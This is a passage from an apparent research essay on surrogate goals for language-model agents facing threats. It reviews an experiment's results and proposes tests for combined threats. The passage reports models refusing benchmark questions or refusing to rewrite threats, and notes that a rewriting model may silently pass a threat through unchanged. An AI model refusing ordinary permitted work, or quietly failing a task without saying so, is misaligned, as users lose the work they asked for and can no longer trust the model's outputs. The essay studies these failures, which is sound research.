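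Let *p*₀ be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *p*₁ the probability that the modified model gives in to the matching surrogate threat. The main measure is the average of

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

over all scenarios. This tests what DiGiovanni calls *concession equivalence*, in the simplest case, where the two threats cost the threatener the same.

With only 20 answers per version, chance alone makes the two rates differ. If both true probabilities are 50%, the observed rates typically differ by about 16 percentage points, and the squared difference averages 0.025 instead of zero. Oesterheld and colleagues subtract an estimate of this error. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can be negative when the two behaviours are very close.

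A true value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points if the gap is the same in every scenario, since the square root of 0.001 is about 0.03. But a gap of 10 points in one scenario out of ten, and none in the rest, also gives 0.001. A threatener who can choose his situation would look for that one scenario, so a low average doesn't rule out an exploitable weakness.

Another test, for side effects, used 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 950 the fire is an accident, and in 266 somebody burns money on purpose, often as performance art. An agent that campaigned against such art would fail Baumann's non-interference requirement.

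### Results

The table summarises the main results. Its last column shows how much the method changed the probability that the model would try to stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Effect on ordinary threats | Change without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse than the others | Poor | Over 10 points |
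| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the others | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Three steps | Close second | None detectable | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | Best | None detectable | About 9 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it handles surrogate threats nearly as well as fine-tuning and has fewer side effects. They say the change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The single prompt also had an inconsistent effect on pointless threats, making some models more likely to give in to them.

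The single prompt also harmed performance on unrelated tasks the most. Claude 3 Opus got much worse on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because it refused more questions. The similarly capable GPT-4 didn't, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements expressing traits such as narcissism or a wish for power. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on any of these tests. The evidence on the personality statements is limited, though, because Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 2,200 of them and kept only the 197 that every combination of model and method had answered.

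GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its results for the three-step method cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Any model trained to avoid writing threats might do the same. The rewriting prompt tells the model to copy the text unchanged if it can't do the task. In practice, that would be worse than an open refusal, because the model would receive the threat to burn money in the last step and ignore it as harmless.

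The scenarios also make rewriting easier than it would be in real life. The restaurant owner, for example, already knows what it would cost the fraudulent company to spread rumours about him, so the model has an obvious replacement for the money-burning threat. Oesterheld and colleagues built in an option for the threatener to argue that burned money should matter to the target, but their published results don't use it. A real threatener would argue this, and might try to confuse the detection step. The study also tests only the target, not whether threateners would switch to burning money.

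All the models are now old. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models. A newer model would probably detect and rewrite threats more reliably, but it might also be better at identifying a threat to burn money as harmless, which could make the single prompt less reliable.

Nobody seems to have published a replication on current models. DiGiovanni (2026) sets out a workflow for related tests in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* and invites collaborators to a private code repository. The tests check whether models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), or reason badly about SPIs. In the earlier agenda, DiGiovanni reports from informal experience that current models are mostly bad at such reasoning, even when given a lot of background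 material. This matters less for the three-step method, because the model only has to recognise one kind of threat and rewrite it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, take the theory in another direction, without language models. They let players agree in advance to burn money, pay each other or trade with an outside party, depending on how a symbolic version of their game turns out. In randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments, made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did.

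### Tracing a combined threat

Oesterheld and colleagues don't describe any condition with a threat against both goals, including in their appendices on prompts and scenarios. The code in their sample scenario rules out such a threat, because it stops with an error unless exactly one of the three kinds of threat is switched on. The study therefore doesn't show how any of the four methods handles a combined threat, but we can make a rough prediction from the prompts.

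Suppose Bob tells Alice's agent that unless she leaves the local market, he will burn $100 of his own money and spend another $100 on advertisements attacking her business. In the detection step, Oesterheld and colleagues ask the model whether the text contains a coercive threat, what the threat is, whether it involves burning banknotes, and whether they belong to the threatener. They also tell the model that any other threats are irrelevant, so it should report a surrogate threat despite the advertisements. But the second question refers to "the" threat, as if there were only one. If the model describes only the advertisements, it may then answer that nobody is burning money. The agent would then respond to the original text and ignore the burning.

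If detection works, the model has to replace the burning with an ordinary threat that also costs $100 and keep everything else word for word, including the advertisements. The prompt doesn't specify which ordinary threat to add, or how it should relate to one that is already there. The model might double the advertising budget or add a different threat, such as Bob paying Alice's supplier to drop her. It might also treat the advertisements as the ordinary threat and only delete the burning.

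These choices lead to very different answers. As before, suppose that spending *m* dollars on advertisements does 10√*m* of harm, that paying the supplier *m* dollars does the same amount, and that Bob carries out half of the threats Alice refuses.

| What the last step sees | Harm it counts | Alice gives in to demands below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of advertisements, with the burning missed or deleted | 100 | 50 |
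| $200 of advertisements | 141 | 71 |
| $100 of advertisements and $100 for the supplier | 200 | 100 |

Pooling would give the second row if advertisements were Bob's only way to harm Alice. The third row may also be correct. If Bob really could turn the supplier against Alice, he could have threatened 200 units of harm with the same money before she had a surrogate goal. But if the model has invented the supplier, Bob gets leverage that he could never have had by threatening ordinary harm. He gets it only by splitting his threat, since a threat to burn $200 might become one to spend $200 on advertisements.

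The last step also has no information about which part of the rewritten threat was originally about burning money, so if Alice wants to break the tie against combined threats, she has to do so outside this step.

The other methods are no easier to predict. The single prompt has no rule for combining the harm that burned money could have done with the harm from a second threat. One model might count two campaigns of $100, for a total harm of 200, while another might count a single campaign of $200. The fine-tuned models learned from examples that each contained one kind of threat, so their training doesn't show them how to combine two.

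A designer could repair the three-step method by making pooling explicit. The detection step would list every sum that Bob says he will burn or spend on harm. The rewriting step would replace the whole threat with a single threat to spend the total on the most harmful thing he could realistically do with it. Ordinary software could check that the totals match before and after rewriting, and could refuse one in a hundred of the combined threats that the model would otherwise accept.

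### A test for combined threats

An experimenter could extend the existing scenarios to find out which rule an agent follows. The basic test would keep the threatener's total spending fixed and vary only how he divides it. With $100, he could spend it all on harm, burn it all, or split it evenly between the two. Scenarios with advertisements or rumours suit this best because the threatener can scale the harm with his spending, which an airline can't do when it cancels a route.

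If the demand is so small that the agent always gives in, or so large that it never does, every rule produces the same response. With the figures above, $100 spent or burned in one way has a leverage of 50, so the experimenter could use one demand below that and one above it. The table shows how an agent that strictly followed each rule would respond to the half-and-half threat.

| How the agent counts | Leverage of the threat | Demand of 40 | Demand of 60 |
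|---|---|---|---|
| Pools the money | 50 | Gives in | Refuses |
| Adds the two harms | 71 | Gives in | Gives in |
| Counts only one half | 35 | Refuses | Refuses |

Real models give in at some rate between 0 and 100%, so the experimenter would compare rates. The most worrying result for Alice would be that the agent gives in more often to the divided threat than to either undivided one, because Bob would then have a reason to include the advertisements even when he could afford to burn the whole sum.

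If the agent gives in less often to the divided threat, it is probably overlooking part of it. An uneven division shows which part. Suppose Bob threatens to burn $80 and spend $20 on advertisements, and demands 40. An agent that overlooks the advertisements still calculates a leverage of about 45 and gives in, but it underestimates real harm. An agent that overlooks the burning calculates a leverage of only 22, so it refuses a demand it should meet.

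Tests with undivided threats can reveal a simpler failure. If the agent gives in more often when Bob threatens to spend everything on harm than when he threatens to burn everything, it undervalues the surrogate, and he can do better by threatening only Alice's original goal. If it gives in equally often to every threat, divided or not, it is pooling, and the designer only has to break the tie between them.

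A higher rate for the divided threat might have nothing to do with surrogate goals, since a model may react more strongly to any two threats than to one. The experimenter can check this by pairing $50 of advertisements with $50 of pineapple pizzas. The agent should respond to this pair as it would to $50 of advertisements alone. The experimenter could also show the divided threats to the unmodified model, which should ignore the burning.

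The experimenter should also vary the total, from a few dollars to sums that only a large company could burn, and raise the demand along with it. A model may treat all large sums of burned money as roughly the same while still distinguishing between large and very large amounts of harm. The surrogate would then have a ceiling, even though the instructions set none, and the rate would stop rising as Bob burns more but keep rising as he spends more on harm. Above that ceiling, Bob would have the same reason to threaten both goals as with a binary surrogate.

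The experimenter needs the plain difference between the rates for this test, because the squared measure gives the same score to an agent that gives in 10 percentage points too often and one that gives in 10 points too rarely. With 101 scenarios and 20 answers for each version, the average difference has a standard error from chance of at most about 1.6 points, so the existing design could detect an average increase of 5 points if the effect is similar across scenarios. Detecting a one-point shift from a tie-breaking rule would take about 200 answers per version.

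The experimenter could train the fine-tuned agents only on undivided threats and test them on divided ones. Oesterheld and colleagues used a similar split, training a model on scenarios where carrying out the threat would be immoral and testing it on the others. If the agent fails on divided threats, the designer would have to add some to the training data and decide the right answers.

The experimenter should also test the threatener's side. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones. To cover combined threats, the experimenter could give a second language model a fixed budget, describe Alice's surrogate goal to it, and let it choose how to divide the money over many rounds. If it learns to keep some money for advertisements, the surrogate isn't deflecting its threats completely. But an unskilled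 threatener might never find a division that works, so the experimenter should also try many divisions systematically and see which one extracts the most from Alice's agent.
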